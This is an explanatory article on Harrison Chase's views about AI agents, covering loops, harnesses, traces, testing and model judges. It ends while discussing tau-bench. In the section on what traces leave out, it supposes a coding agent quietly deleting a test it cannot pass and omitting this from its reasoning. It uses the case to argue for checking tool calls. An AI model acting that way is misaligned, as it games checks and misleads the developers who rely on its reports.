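# Harrison Chase on Latent Space and other podcasts: his views on AI agents, 2023 to 2026

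## Who is Harrison Chase, and where has he talked about agents?

Harrison Chase is the co-founder and chief executive of LangChain, a San Francisco company that makes software for building AI agents. In an agent, a language model (an AI system that takes in and produces text) chooses the steps of a task, whereas an ordinary program follows steps its developer set in advance. Since 2023, Chase has explained on podcasts and at investors' events why agents fail, how developers should build and test them, and when people should check their work. He focuses on whether agents work reliably, and most of his examples come from coding, research and customer support. He told the Wall Street Journal in November 2026 that "the agent's behavior is the hard part to control" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*).

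Chase studied statistics and computer science at Harvard and came to both through sport. He told the hosts of Latent Space's *The Point of LangChain* in 2023 that he joined a student sports analytics club in his first year, began with spreadsheets and learned to code because he wanted better statistics. AI Engineer's conference biography, *Harrison Chase*, lists his next two jobs as engineering roles at Kensho Technologies from July 2017 to October 2019 and then at Robust Intelligence until January 2023. At a Robust Intelligence hackathon, he and three colleagues built a bot that answered questions from the company's internal notes and chat messages.

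By September 2022 he knew he would leave, and he was going to meetups where a few developers were experimenting with language models. They kept writing the same code, so Chase put the common parts into a small Python package, which he announced on Twitter on October 24, 2022. Most of the people he met were building startups and he could not borrow their code, so he worked from open-source and academic examples. The first release included three ready-made programs: one that operated a web browser, one that did arithmetic (which the models of the day could not do) and one that answered questions by searching. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and interest in the package soared. Chase (2025), *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, says he and his co-founder, Ankush Gola, started the company in February 2023; Latent Space's notes give January as the date of legal incorporation.

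### What he means by an agent

Chase gave his fullest definition of an agent in June 2024, in *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, the first episode of the venture firm Sequoia Capital's podcast Training Data. He calls an application an agent when the language model decides its control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order. In a chain, the developer fixes the sequence beforehand. His example is a program that answers questions from a store of documents. If the program is a chain, it always writes a search query, fetches documents and composes an answer. An agent may answer immediately, or it may search, read the results and search twice more before answering.

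The two differ by degree. Chase placed the router, a program in which the model only picks one of several prepared paths, at one end of a range, and autonomous programs that leave every choice to the model at the other. Much of his advice since then concerns how far along that range a developer should go.

A language model on its own can only write text. It needs tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code, to look things up or take actions. The model writes the name of a tool and the input for it, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. In *Language Agents*, a 2024 Latent Space episode, Chase named the browser, the search engine and the code runner as the common tools, and said that teams with agents in production mostly write their own.

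The simplest agent design repeats that exchange in a loop. The model picks a tool, sees the result and picks again until it decides that it is done. Chase recalled that LangChain's first demonstration probably had two tools, a search engine and a calculator. A common test at the time was to find the age of the actress Olivia Wilde's boyfriend and raise it to the power of 0.23. To do this, the model has to search for the man's name, then his age, pass the number to the calculator and stop. If the first search finds nothing useful, the model can try other words, whereas a chain could do so only if its developer had foreseen the failure. The loop owes much to ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a method by the researcher Shunyu Yao and colleagues in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions.

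By mid-2026 Chase had a shorter definition. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness* that what people really mean by an agent is "an LLM [large language model] running in a loop calling tools". This is narrower than the 2024 definition because it excludes routers, which the earlier wording counted as slightly agentic.

His vocabulary for the software around the model has changed too. In 2024 he used the term "cognitive architecture" for the path that data and model calls take from a user's input to the output. The loop is a very simple cognitive architecture. In the later talk he described an agent as a model, context and a harness. Context is everything the model sees at a given step, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. The harness is the software that runs the loop and gives the model the right context at the right time.

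### What LangChain makes

The company and its first product share a name. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*, describes three open-source packages, which anyone may use free of charge, and one paid suite:

- LangChain, the original framework, connects a language model to tools and data with little code.
- LangGraph gives developers closer control over an agent's steps, links several agents together and can hold an action until a person approves it.
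- Deep Agents is a ready-made harness with a planning tool, a file store and subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a job.
- LangSmith, the paid suite, keeps traces (step-by-step records of what went into and came out of the model and its tools) and helps developers test, deploy and maintain agents.

Chase describes the later products as responses to complaints about earlier ones. In his 2025 retrospective, he writes that model calls kept going wrong largely because the model had the wrong context. LangSmith, which went into beta in the summer of 2023, let developers see that context. That same summer, critics sharply attacked the LangChain framework, including in posts titled "LangChain is Pointless" and "The Problem with LangChain". Latent Space's hosts put the main criticism to Chase, that the package was wordy and complicated for jobs that sometimes needed ten lines of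 code. He replied that his team took the posts seriously and had already revised the documentation. Two years later he conceded much more, including hidden prompts and updates that broke existing programs. He could fix those problems, but it was harder to address the complaint that the shortcuts that helped beginners got in the way of anyone customising an application for real use.

LangGraph, launched in early 2024, gave developers that control but was harder to learn. In October 2025 the company rebuilt the LangChain framework around the loop, on top of LangGraph. Chase built the first version of Deep Agents over a weekend and described it publicly in July 2025.

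The labels for these packages are not fully settled. In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, Chase (2025) calls LangChain a framework, LangGraph a runtime (the layer that executes an agent) and Deep Agents a harness, though he admits to "murkiness and overlap". Runkle (2026) uses the same three labels in *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph*, a post on the company's blog. But Chase called LangChain itself a minimal harness in his mid-2026 talk.

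### Where he has spoken

Chase's hosts are developers' podcasts, venture investors, and companies that sell to the same customers as he does. Four of the thirteen guest appearances in the table were on Sequoia Capital's platforms. They are the 2024 interview, the 2026 talk on harnesses, a second Training Data interview (*Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*), and a talk at the firm's AI Ascent conference (*LIVE*) on ambient agents, which start work in response to events such as an incoming email. Two other publishers describe their episodes in some detail: TWIML AI's *The Building Blocks of Agentic Systems with Harrison Chase* (2024) and NVIDIA AI Podcast's *Harrison Chase of LangChain on Deep Agents, LangSmith, and Earning Trust*. Chase also hosts LangChain's *Max Agency*, where he interviews people who build agents.

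| Date | Programme | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Gradient Dissent | Lukas Biewald, Weights & Biases | Building applications on language models |
| September 2023 | Latent Space | Alessio Fanelli and Shawn Wang ("Swyx") | LangChain's origin, chains and agents, LangSmith, the critics |
| February 2024 | Unsupervised Learning | Jacob Effron, Redpoint | The state of agents and of testing |
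| March 2024 | No Priors | Sarah Guo and Elad Gil | LangChain and the building of agents |
| June 2024 | Training Data | Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, Sequoia Capital | What an agent is, cognitive architectures |
| August 2024 | TWIML AI | Sam Charrington | Frameworks, retrieval, degrees of agency |
| September 2024 | Latent Space | Fanelli and Wang, with Chase as guest host | Shunyu Yao's research on agents |
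| 2025 | AI Ascent | Sequoia Capital | Ambient agents and human approval |
| January 2026 | Training Data | Huang and Grady, Sequoia Capital | Long-running agents, harnesses, traces |
| March 2026 | The MAD Podcast | Matt Turck, FirstMark | The software around agents |
| March 2026 | Beyond the Pilot | VentureBeat | Agents in companies |
| 2026 | NVIDIA AI Podcast | Nvidia | Deep Agents, LangSmith, trust in agents |
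| Mid-2026 | Own Your Intelligence | Sequoia Capital | Harnesses and evaluation |
| 2026 | Max Agency | Chase himself | Interviews with builders of agents |

Some of these dates are inferences. Latent Space released the episode with Yao after OpenAI released its o1 model and before its developer day, which puts the episode in the second half of September 2024. Sequoia gives no date for the AI Ascent talk, but in it Chase mentions deep research assistants and promotes LangGraph Platform, a service that LangChain folded into LangSmith in October 2025. The date for Own Your Intelligence is an estimate.

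Release dates can also mislead in a field that moves this fast. In the first Training Data interview, Chase mentions that the RSA security conference is on that week, so he was speaking in early May 2024, about a month before the episode came out. Metacast's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) dates the second interview to January 21, 2026, but in it Chase places a turning point in "June, July of this year" and plainly means 2025.

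### How far to trust the record

Chase sells the tools he recommends. When he says that developers must see what context reached the model and test every change, he is describing what LangSmith, LangChain's source of revenue, does. When he said in 2024 that the best agents sat midway between chains and full autonomy, LangGraph was the company's product for building such agents. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and it may well be why he built the products. But he has little reason to discuss developers who manage with a few lines of their own code, and his success stories tend to involve companies with ties to LangChain. In 2024 he pointed to Elastic, where LangChain had helped with the work, and in 2026 he described an experiment with the legal AI firm Harvey, which Dina lists among LangSmith's users.

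His remarks against his own interest deserve more weight. He told the audience at Own Your Intelligence that newcomers could start with Deep Agents or just as well with Codex or Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said that some financial customers found Deep Agents "way too scary". When asked whether harnesses would converge on one design, he said he did not know.

Sequoia's interest is just as direct. Huang writes in *LangChain* that the firm led LangChain's Series A, its first large funding round after the seed money, and Sequoia invested again in November 2026. It had also backed Chase's previous employer, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with LangChain*. At AI Ascent, the firm's Konstantine Buhler brought him on stage as "our very own Harrison Chase", and the audience at Own Your Intelligence was mostly founders from Sequoia's portfolio, all of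 them possible customers. Huang is therefore speaking as an investor when he praises Chase's foresight about agents. The interviews are still useful. In 2024 Huang confronted Chase with a coding agent that solved only 12.5% of its test problems, and Grady asked whether hand-built structure was only a stopgap, which drew out some of Chase's most testable predictions.

Other hosts are also professional investors: Fanelli at Decibel, Effron at Redpoint, Guo at Conviction, Turck at FirstMark, and Gil on his own account. Dina names none of them or their firms as investors in the November 2026 round. They could still have small or older holdings, and people who fund AI startups have a general reason to want agents to succeed. Biewald's company sold its own developer tools, and Nvidia uses LangSmith and sells the chips that agents run on.

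The most reliable sources for his exact words are the full transcripts that Sequoia publishes for its four recordings and Latent Space for its two, though their quality varies. From 33:19 to 34:17, the 2023 Latent Space transcript just repeats the word "Yeah" as the conversation moves from false answers by models to OpenAI's rivals. Around minute 42, a question about LangChain's old website is labeled as Chase's, and part of his reply as Wang's. Shortly afterwards, the start of his answer about programming languages is run together with Fanelli's question.

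Smaller errors can change the meaning. In the text of the 2024 Training Data interview, Chase explains cognitive architecture by asking what a developer uses "these algorithms" for, but he almost certainly said "LLMs". The 2026 interview has gaps marked as inaudible, including one in the middle of a sentence about why harnesses improved. The text of the Own Your Intelligence talk reads far more smoothly than his other appearances and has editorial insertions in brackets, so an editor may have changed some of his wording. In the Latent Space episode with Yao, Chase mostly asks the questions, and many of the ideas are Yao's. The published summaries of the TWIML and Nvidia episodes show what Chase discussed and when, but give almost none of his reasoning.

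## How much does Chase think a language model should decide for itself?

Chase has advised giving models more control as they have improved. In 2023 he told developers to fix the steps in advance and let the model make only the decisions that a fixed sequence handled badly. In 2024 he favoured designs in which the model makes some choices within a structure set by a person. By 2026 he recommended starting with a model in a loop and adding structure where the job needs it.

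### Start with a chain

Chase told Latent Space's hosts in 2023 that a chain is cheaper and easier to control, but an agent better handles the many rare situations that the developer did not foresee.

His example was a program that answers questions by querying a SQL database. LangChain's fixed chain took the user's question, fetched descriptions of the tables that seemed relevant, had the model write a query, ran it and returned the result or a summary. Every stage can go wrong, and a fixed chain then either continues anyway or stops. The user may only have typed "hi", so there is nothing to look up. The chain may fetch the wrong table descriptions, so the model doesn't know where the data is. The model may write a query that the database rejects, or one that runs but returns something unexpected.

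The SQL agent has the same operations available as separate tools, and the model chooses which to use. The model can answer a greeting without using any of them. If its first query names a column that doesn't exist, it receives the error message, looks up the table again and writes a better query. This makes the agent's behaviour less predictable and requires more calls to the model, so Chase wanted a limit on how long an agent could run and a way to see what it was doing.

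Chase recommended that most people build the chain first, find out where it breaks, and let the model decide only at those points. For instance, if the queries often return irrelevant data, the developer can let the model make several queries. He said a system can combine both approaches, since an agent can call chains and a chain can contain an agent.

### Why AutoGPT failed, according to Chase in 2024

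AutoGPT was an open-source program that ran a language model in a loop and let it make every decision. It became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in the spring of 2023, but the excitement had faded by late summer. In June 2024, Chase told Sequoia Capital's hosts that AutoGPT was too general and too unconstrained. Businesses wanted to automate particular jobs and had rules about how to do them.

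He recommended custom cognitive architectures instead, in which the developer lays out the application as a graph. The graph might start with fixed checks and then let the model choose among three next steps, some of which loop back or split into smaller ones. This means a person has done much of the planning. Chase thought building such a graph was worth the effort when it captured something specific to the company, such as how its support team handles a complaint.

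Sequoia Capital's *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, a companion article to the interview, adds that agents in this middle ground are the hardest to build. A fully autonomous agent takes very little code, and a simple chain is mostly predictable. In between, the developer has to track the application's state while the model makes unpredictable choices.

### ReAct, planning and reflection

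Chase described the general-purpose designs of the time as fixes for specific weaknesses in the models. Early models often couldn't work out even the first step of a task. Chain-of-thought prompting helped by asking the model to reason step by step before answering. ReAct added the same kind of reasoning to the agent's loop.

Shunyu Yao told Latent Space, with Chase as guest host, that he got the idea from text adventure games. Researchers' programs played these games by trying moves for millions of steps without understanding the words. A human player who sees a monster reasons that she must first fetch the sword from the next room, and Yao wanted a language model to do the same. His late 2021 prototype did not work well because the games were too hard. The method worked when he applied it at Google to simpler games and to looking things up in Wikipedia.

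Yao credited ReAct with the ideas that a single method can handle many tools and that a model should reason in words as it uses them. By 2024 developers had largely dropped ReAct's original prompt, because AI companies had trained models to call tools and reason without it. Chase wondered whether the newer agents should still be called ReAct agents. Yao thought explicit reasoning was still useful, especially with tools unlike those in the model's training.

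Chase told Sequoia that models were still bad at long-term planning and at recognising when they had finished. A model in a bare loop might write a five-step plan, do the first step and report that it was done. Explicit planning adds a separate call in which the model writes the whole plan, and the software then takes it through the steps one at a time. Reflection adds a call in which the model checks its own result, so it may catch a wrong answer from a web search and search again before it replies.

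But reflection helps only if the model can tell good work from bad. Yao gave the example of mathematics without tools, where judging a line of reasoning may be as hard as solving the problem. Code is easier to judge, because a failed program produces an error message. Chase said that LangChain had no ready-made reflection component, although developers used the idea inside specific applications. They used tree of thoughts even less. In this method, also Yao's, the model explores several lines of reasoning and chooses among them, which takes more computing and is harder to build. Chase also asked whether such techniques would still matter when the next models came out.

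### The forecast of June 2024

That concern shaped his reply when Pat Grady asked whether custom designs were a stopgap. Chase expected complicated designs that could serve any agent, such as a planning step or a reflection loop, to disappear as AI companies trained those behaviors into their models. He expected the simple loop to last. He also expected custom designs to last, because a general model would never contain a particular company's way of working.

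He did not expect models to become so good at planning that the loop would be the best way to do things, for reasons of efficiency and reliability. If one step always follows another, the developer can put them in that order so that the model doesn't have to decide. A model's output also varies from run to run, and a large company wants to know that a required step will always happen.

### The loop starts to work

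In January 2026 Chase told Sequoia Capital's hosts that running a model in a loop had begun to "really, really work". LangChain noticed the change in about June or July 2025, though he was unsure of the exact date. Claude Code, the research assistant Deep Research and the general-purpose agent Manus were becoming popular then, and all three used this loop but managed the model's context more cleverly. Chase thought many programmers noticed the change only in November and December, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, dates the change to around Christmas 2025.

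Chase now had a different explanation for AutoGPT's failure, saying that its basic idea had been right but the models and the software around them weren't good enough. Two months later he told VentureBeat that AutoGPT had the same architecture as today's best agents. This was only partly a reversal, since in 2024 he had also said that models struggled to plan. But developers should add constraints if AutoGPT failed because it was unconstrained, whereas they need a better model if its model was too weak. The success of loop-based agents in coding and research favours the later explanation for those tasks.

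The company-specific rules remained, but Chase said much of what developers used to build into a graph had moved into the tools and written instructions. The complexity was the same, he said, but in ordinary language. He still thought long-running agents were best at producing first drafts for a person to review.

### What goes into a harness

Long runs are hard because small error rates compound. If a job has 200 independent steps that must all succeed, a 99% chance of success per step gives the whole job only a 13% chance. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 82%. This example is an illustration and does not come from Chase.

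This calculation doesn't apply to agents that correct their errors. An agent with the 99% rate that catches and repairs nine in ten of its failures does as well as one with the 99.9% rate. Repair on that scale is realistic. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 responses to visible failures in difficult command-line tasks. The most common response was to diagnose or patch the problem, which worked in 116 of 133 cases.

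Much of a harness exists to keep the model on course over such runs. Chase calls nearly all of this "context engineering", which means getting the right information to the model in the right form at the right time.

The planning tool is essentially a to-do list. The model writes down its steps and updates the list as it goes, so at step four of 200 it can see what it has done and what comes next. In the planning designs of 2024, the software enforced the order of the steps, but with this tool the model can change the plan.

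A file system gives the agent somewhere to put material that would otherwise fill its context window. If a tool returns a very long document, the harness can save it as a file and let the model look up the parts it needs. Chase said he believed "very, very strongly" that every long-running agent needs this. With a real file system and permission to run code, the model can also write small programs to do parts of the job.

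In compaction, the harness replaces older messages with a summary as the context window fills up. It can keep the originals in a file in case the summary omits something important. In January Chase said that the harness's author usually decided when to compact. He said Anthropic had a way to let the model decide, but he saw few people using it. By March he said the trend was toward giving the model more control over what goes into its context window.

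Each subagent works in its own context, and only its final message returns to the main agent. This keeps the main agent's context short, but it caused a failure in LangChain's own harness. A subagent would do a lot of work and then finish with something like "Look at my work above", but the main agent could not see that work. The harness therefore needs instructions for the main agent to brief its subagents fully and for the subagents to put everything important in their final message. Chase said the prompts in some harnesses run to hundreds of lines.

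Skills are sets of instructions for particular jobs. The main prompt stays short, and the model reads the relevant skill when it needs it.

### Does the harness matter as much as the model?

According to Sequoia's summary of the January interview, harness and context engineering "are as important as model quality". Chase was more cautious in the transcript, saying that progress came from both models and harnesses, and that the two were hard to separate because AI companies train their models on the kinds of tools that harnesses use.

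LangChain has published evidence in favour of harnesses. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, describes how the company raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The team told the agent to plan, build, test and fix, and reminded it to check its work before it stopped. They also gave it a map of its working directory, warned it when time was running short and suggested a new approach when it kept editing the same file.

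The gain is about 12 tasks, and part of it is specific to the test. The team found its improvements by studying the agent's failures on the same benchmark it used for the final score, and Trivedy gives no result on new tasks. Time limits also had a large effect on the score. With the model's reasoning at the highest setting throughout, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next setting down. Trivedy acknowledges that real programming rarely has such strict limits.

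Independent comparisons of finished harnesses have mostly found smaller effects. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for either product over METR's own general-purpose harnesses. Opus 4.5 did about as well in a plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code. METR noted that companies design these products for use with a person present, but its test runs had none.

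*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) added a control that earlier comparisons lacked by rerunning the same model in the same harness to measure how much results vary by chance. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a far simpler harness with a single command-line tool and no compaction. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models. The harness had a bigger effect on cost. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

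Even so, a harness can suit one model and hamper another. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Li and colleagues found larger differences on the 63 tasks they used from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and only 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. They traced some failures to simple features of the harnesses. For example, PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits.

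*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The size of these effects depends on which models and harnesses are compared. The harness will look more important if the models are similar in strength or if one harness is badly matched to its model. The evidence supports Chase's more careful statement that harnesses have to fit their models, but not the idea that a more elaborate harness generally adds as much as a better model.

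### How the forecast turned out

Chase was right that the loop would last. In his mid-2026 talk for Sequoia Capital, he called it the core of "pretty much every agent out there today". But he also predicted that it would not become the best way to do things, and he was wrong about that for coding and research, the areas where he says long-running agents work best.

Chase said he still saw custom designs in specialised workflows, though developers relied on them less than in 2023 and 2024, when models couldn't manage the loop. Many of LangChain's customers in financial services wanted them for predictability and control, which is the reliability argument he made in 2024. This is his own account of his customers, but the reasoning is sound wherever a missed step would do serious harm. InfoQ's *The Evolution of Agentic Harnesses*, from October 2026, also advises engineers to choose the simplest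 design that meets their needs for reliability, speed and cost.

The prediction about complicated generic designs was half right. Models took over much of the reasoning and planning that developers once had to prompt for, and McAteer describes engineers deleting parts of the harness as models become able to do the same work. *Beyond the Model* (2026) gives this some support. On a standard set of software repairs, the advantage of complex harnesses over mini-SWE-agent shrank as models grew stronger, though the pattern was uneven in some model families.

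Yet a modern harness such as Deep Agents is itself complicated and generic, and it still includes planning. Checking hasn't disappeared either. The most common failure Trivedy's team saw was an agent that reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. Reflection steps addressed the same fault in 2024. Trivedy expects reminders to check to become unnecessary as models improve. Chase did not predict how harnesses would manage context. He said in January 2026 that nobody could have known two years earlier that harnesses built around file systems would work best, because AI companies were not yet training models for them as much.

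### Who should build a harness?

In January 2026 Chase thought that in the long run most people would use a harness from LangChain or someone else rather than build their own, because building a harness is much harder than building a framework. Coding companies were the exception, since nearly all of them were making their own. By the middle of the year he was advising more customisation for tasks further from what the models were trained on.

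The two positions are compatible if customising means altering an existing harness. Deep Agents lets developers insert their own code before the model runs or around a tool call, so a company can change how the agent summarises its history without rebuilding the loop. Chase gave the example of legal work. The job as a whole is unfamiliar to the models, so a legal AI company will probably want its own harness. But the agent also edits files, and OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to do that differently, so the custom harness should keep the editing tool each model was trained to use. Both pieces of advice also suit LangChain's business.

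Independent evidence on unfamiliar tasks is limited and mixed. Li and colleagues compared the model Kimi K3 in two general harnesses on professional work. One harness led by 25 points on 19 life-science tasks and trailed by 2 points on 18 computing and mathematics tasks, which fits the idea that the harness matters more outside programming. But Liu and Han gave a DeepSeek model 400 spreadsheet tasks in three harnesses and could rule out any difference larger than 2 points. Neither team tested a harness made for the field being tested.

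LangChain itself tries several harnesses. One of its products, LangSmith Engine, is an agent that searches other agents' traces for faults and suggests fixes. When the team ran Deep Agents, Codex and Claude Code on a benchmark made for Engine, Codex did well by writing many small scripts for its own use, and the team built that technique into Engine's harness.

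## How does Chase say developers can tell whether an agent works?

Chase tells developers to record every step an agent takes and to build their tests from those records. He was already giving this advice in 2023, when critics were asking whether LangChain did anything useful.

### Prompts and data are the hard part

In the top comment on "LangChain is Pointless", one of that summer's critical posts, a reader estimated that developers spent about 5% of their time on orchestration, the work of connecting model calls and tools, which LangChain automated. The other 95% went to writing prompts and preparing data.

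Chase largely agreed. He told Latent Space's hosts that orchestration was perhaps a little more than 5%, but that prompts and data were big problems, especially in complex chains and agents where developers couldn't see what was going on. He said this was part of the reason for building LangSmith. A single prompt might contain instructions, earlier messages, the user's question and several retrieved documents, and formatting all of that correctly mattered a lot. Even moving the instructions from the beginning to the end could affect whether the model forgot them.

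LangChain released LangSmith the same month, so it was not a response to that comment. But LangSmith works without the LangChain framework, so a developer who agreed with the critics could still become a customer.

### What the model sees at step 14

If a program calls a model once, the developer knows what the model saw because the developer's own code assembled the prompt. Chase told Sequoia Capital's hosts in January 2026 that nobody can tell from an agent's code what the context will be at step 14, because the 13 steps before it "could pull arbitrary things in". A search at step 3 might return an outdated price list, for example, and every later step would then rely on it.

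A trace lets the developer check that context. In mid-2026 Chase still blamed bad context for more failures than weak models.

He gave an example of such a fault in *In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do* (Chase, 2026). An agent makes the same failed request five times and gives up. The retry code works, but the agent ignores the error message and never changes its request. A developer can see this only in the trace. The developer can then load the agent's exact state from just before the mistake into a test window, change the prompt or the context, and see if the model chooses better.

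Chase now gives traces a bigger role than he did at first. In 2023 he described logging as something developers could turn on and ignore 95% of the time, until something broke. By 2026 he said developers used traces from the start of a project. When users report a problem with Deep Agents, his team asks for a trace, whereas it would once have asked for the code.

### What a trace leaves out

In the same essay, Chase writes that traces document what an agent "actually did and why". A trace does show what the agent did, as long as the software records everything. Saying it also shows why is too strong, because a trace can include the reasoning the model wrote down but not the computation that produced its decision. Chase was more careful in the January interview, where he said the truth is technically in the model's billions of parameters, but "you can't really do anything with that".

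A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. A coding agent might delete a test it can't pass and never mention it, so someone who read only the reasoning would think the agent had fixed the code.

The trace would still show the deletion, because the agent needed a tool to do it. So it is safer to judge an agent by its tool calls and their results, and to treat its explanations as clues. Chase's test window can provide better evidence about causes. If removing one document from the context consistently changes the model's choice over repeated runs, that document probably mattered. A single rerun proves little because the model's output varies between runs.

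Calling traces the source of truth also helps Chase sell LangSmith. *A code toolkit raised $300 million this month* (Rojas, 2026) reports that LangChain raised its latest funding to expand that product. Developers still have strong reason to record what an agent did, but a record doesn't show whether the work was good.

### More companies watch their agents than test them

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* suggests that many companies can observe their agents but don't test them on prepared examples. The latest published edition of the survey covers 1,340 responses collected between November 18 and December 2, 2025. Of the respondents, 89% had a way to observe their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps, but only 52% tested agents on a prepared set of examples. Even among those with agents in use, 23% did no evaluation. Quality, which included accuracy, consistency and keeping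 to company policy, was the most common barrier to putting agents into use, named by 32% of respondents, followed by slow responses at 20%.

Quality also came first in LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), which had a similar number of respondents. But neither sample represents companies in general. In the later edition, 63% of respondents worked in technology and 49% at companies with fewer than 100 people. LangChain's customers and users are probably overrepresented too. In November 2026 the company was recruiting respondents for the next edition on its blog, above *The Agent Lake*, with a chance to win LangChain merchandise.

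### How to build a test

In his slides for a 2023 course, *Evaluation Of LLM Chains and Agents*, Chase named two obstacles to testing: developers usually start with an idea and no test data, and the standard automatic measures work badly on free text. He suggested having a model write test questions from the company's documents, then adding real cases as people used the product.

Chase has since made real cases central to his advice. In *LangChain Interrupt 2025 Agent Evaluations*, a talk at his company's conference, he said that academic test sets don't reflect how people use a particular application and often come from a different field. A developer can take a failed run from the traces, correct the answer and keep it as a test. This bases the tests on problems users have actually had, though it can't cover problems they haven't met yet.

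Chase uses exact checks where they exist. In 2023 his team was testing a program that had to produce JSON, a structured data format, and checked whether ordinary software could read the output. Such checks are inexpensive to run and give the same result every time, but valid JSON can still contain the wrong facts.

Chase told Sequoia Capital's hosts in 2024 that testing an agent differs from testing ordinary software in three ways. People often compare two answers side by side, because it can be easier to say which is better than to score either one. An agent may never pass every test, so developers have to track its pass rate over time. And people need to look at the results more often, because software can check that two equals two as well as a person can, but can't so easily check whether a research report is useful.

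An agent's pass rate varies by chance. If a developer's 100-task test varied as much as Liu and Han's, about 13 tasks would switch between passing and failing from one identical run to the next. Those changes would partly cancel out, but a difference of three or four points in the pass rate could easily be luck.

Chase also wants testing to continue after release, when real users ask questions that the developer didn't expect. The agent can run checks while it works and correct itself before it answers. These checks take time and money, so in 2025 he recommended them where mistakes are serious or nobody is waiting for a quick reply.

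Chase also looks to users for evidence, but he has changed his mind about how to collect it. In 2023 he wanted to build test sets from answers that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. By mid-2026 he said that "no one really does that", and he advised designing products so that developers can learn what users think from how they normally use them. For example, if a user rewrites most of an agent's draft, developers can see from the edits where it fell short.

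### Can a model grade another model?

Many answers can't be checked exactly, and having people read them all is slow. In 2023 Chase was already using language models to judge answers. He told Latent Space's hosts that the models weren't perfect, but that his team found them better than BLEU, an older measure that compares an answer's wording with a reference text. He wouldn't trust a score of 0.82 as exact, but he used the scores to choose which answers to read, perhaps ten out of a hundred.

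By 2025 he called model judges powerful but hard to set up, because the developer has to write and test a second prompt to grade the output of the first. LangChain was building tools for this, based partly on work by the researchers Eugene Yan and Shreya Shankar. People score a sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores, and the developer adjusts the judge until its scores agree with theirs. If the scores later diverge, the developer repeats the process.

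In January 2026 Huang recalled once emailing Chase to ask if model judges were viable. Chase now said that they were and that people were using them both before and after release. But he repeated the condition that the judge has to match human judgment, or "your grader's just bad".

A made-up example shows why the condition matters. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and gets 50 wrong. A judge flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, which comes to 45 real failures and 95 good answers. The failure rate appears to be 14% when it is really 5%. But a person who reads only the 140 flagged conversations will find 45 of the 50 failures, so the judge is still useful in the way Chase described in 2023.

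Developers can also use human labels to correct the score. Once people have measured how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the developer can work back from 14% to 5%. The correction holds only while those error rates stay the same, and a new version of the agent or a new kind of question may change them. A judge may also miss the agent's mistakes if both run on the same model and share its gaps in knowledge. So developers need to keep collecting human labels for as long as they use the judge.

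This probably explains why people still do so much of the checking. In LangChain's late-2025 survey, 60% reported using human review and 53% reported using model judges. Running a judge on every trace also soon becomes expensive. LangChain has trained small models for this purpose, and Chase said an experiment with Harvey had made some of these evaluations much cheaper.

### What a Harbor task contains

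Chase recommends that any company with an important agent build its own benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing versions. In his mid-2026 talk for Sequoia Capital, he said that Harbor, an open-source program from the makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, was becoming the standard way to do this.

A Harbor task has four parts. The environment describes the computer system the agent will work in, including its files and software. The instructions are the prompt. The tests score the agent's work after it has finished, and they can run code or use a model or another agent as the judge. The fourth part is a reference solution, which is used to check the task itself. Harbor runs each task in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its environment, so many tasks can run at once without interfering with one another. The developer can then compare models and harnesses on accuracy, speed and cost.

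Chase called the model solution "not that interesting", but it is important for catching faulty tasks. If the tests reject a solution known to be right, the fault is in the task. The model solution can't show whether the tests also accept bad work, so somebody still has to try wrong answers and read some of the passing runs. Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, also stress how much work a useful evaluation takes, from defining tasks with expert knowledge to checking that the results support the claims based on them.

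### Succeeding every time

An average score can hide how dependable an agent is. Shunyu Yao raised this problem in the 2024 Latent Space episode with Chase while discussing tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents that grew out of work with the startup Sierra. In mathematics or coding, a model can make a hundred attempts and succeed if one is right, but a customer-service agent has to do simple things correctly for nearly every customer.

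In tau-bench, one language model plays the customer and the agent under test tries to help. Fanelli asked why a model that could play the customer couldn't also do the agent's job. Yao replied that the two have different information. The customer knows what she wants, such as the second-cheapest flight that meets certain conditions. The agent has the company's rules and booking tools and must work out which flight that is.

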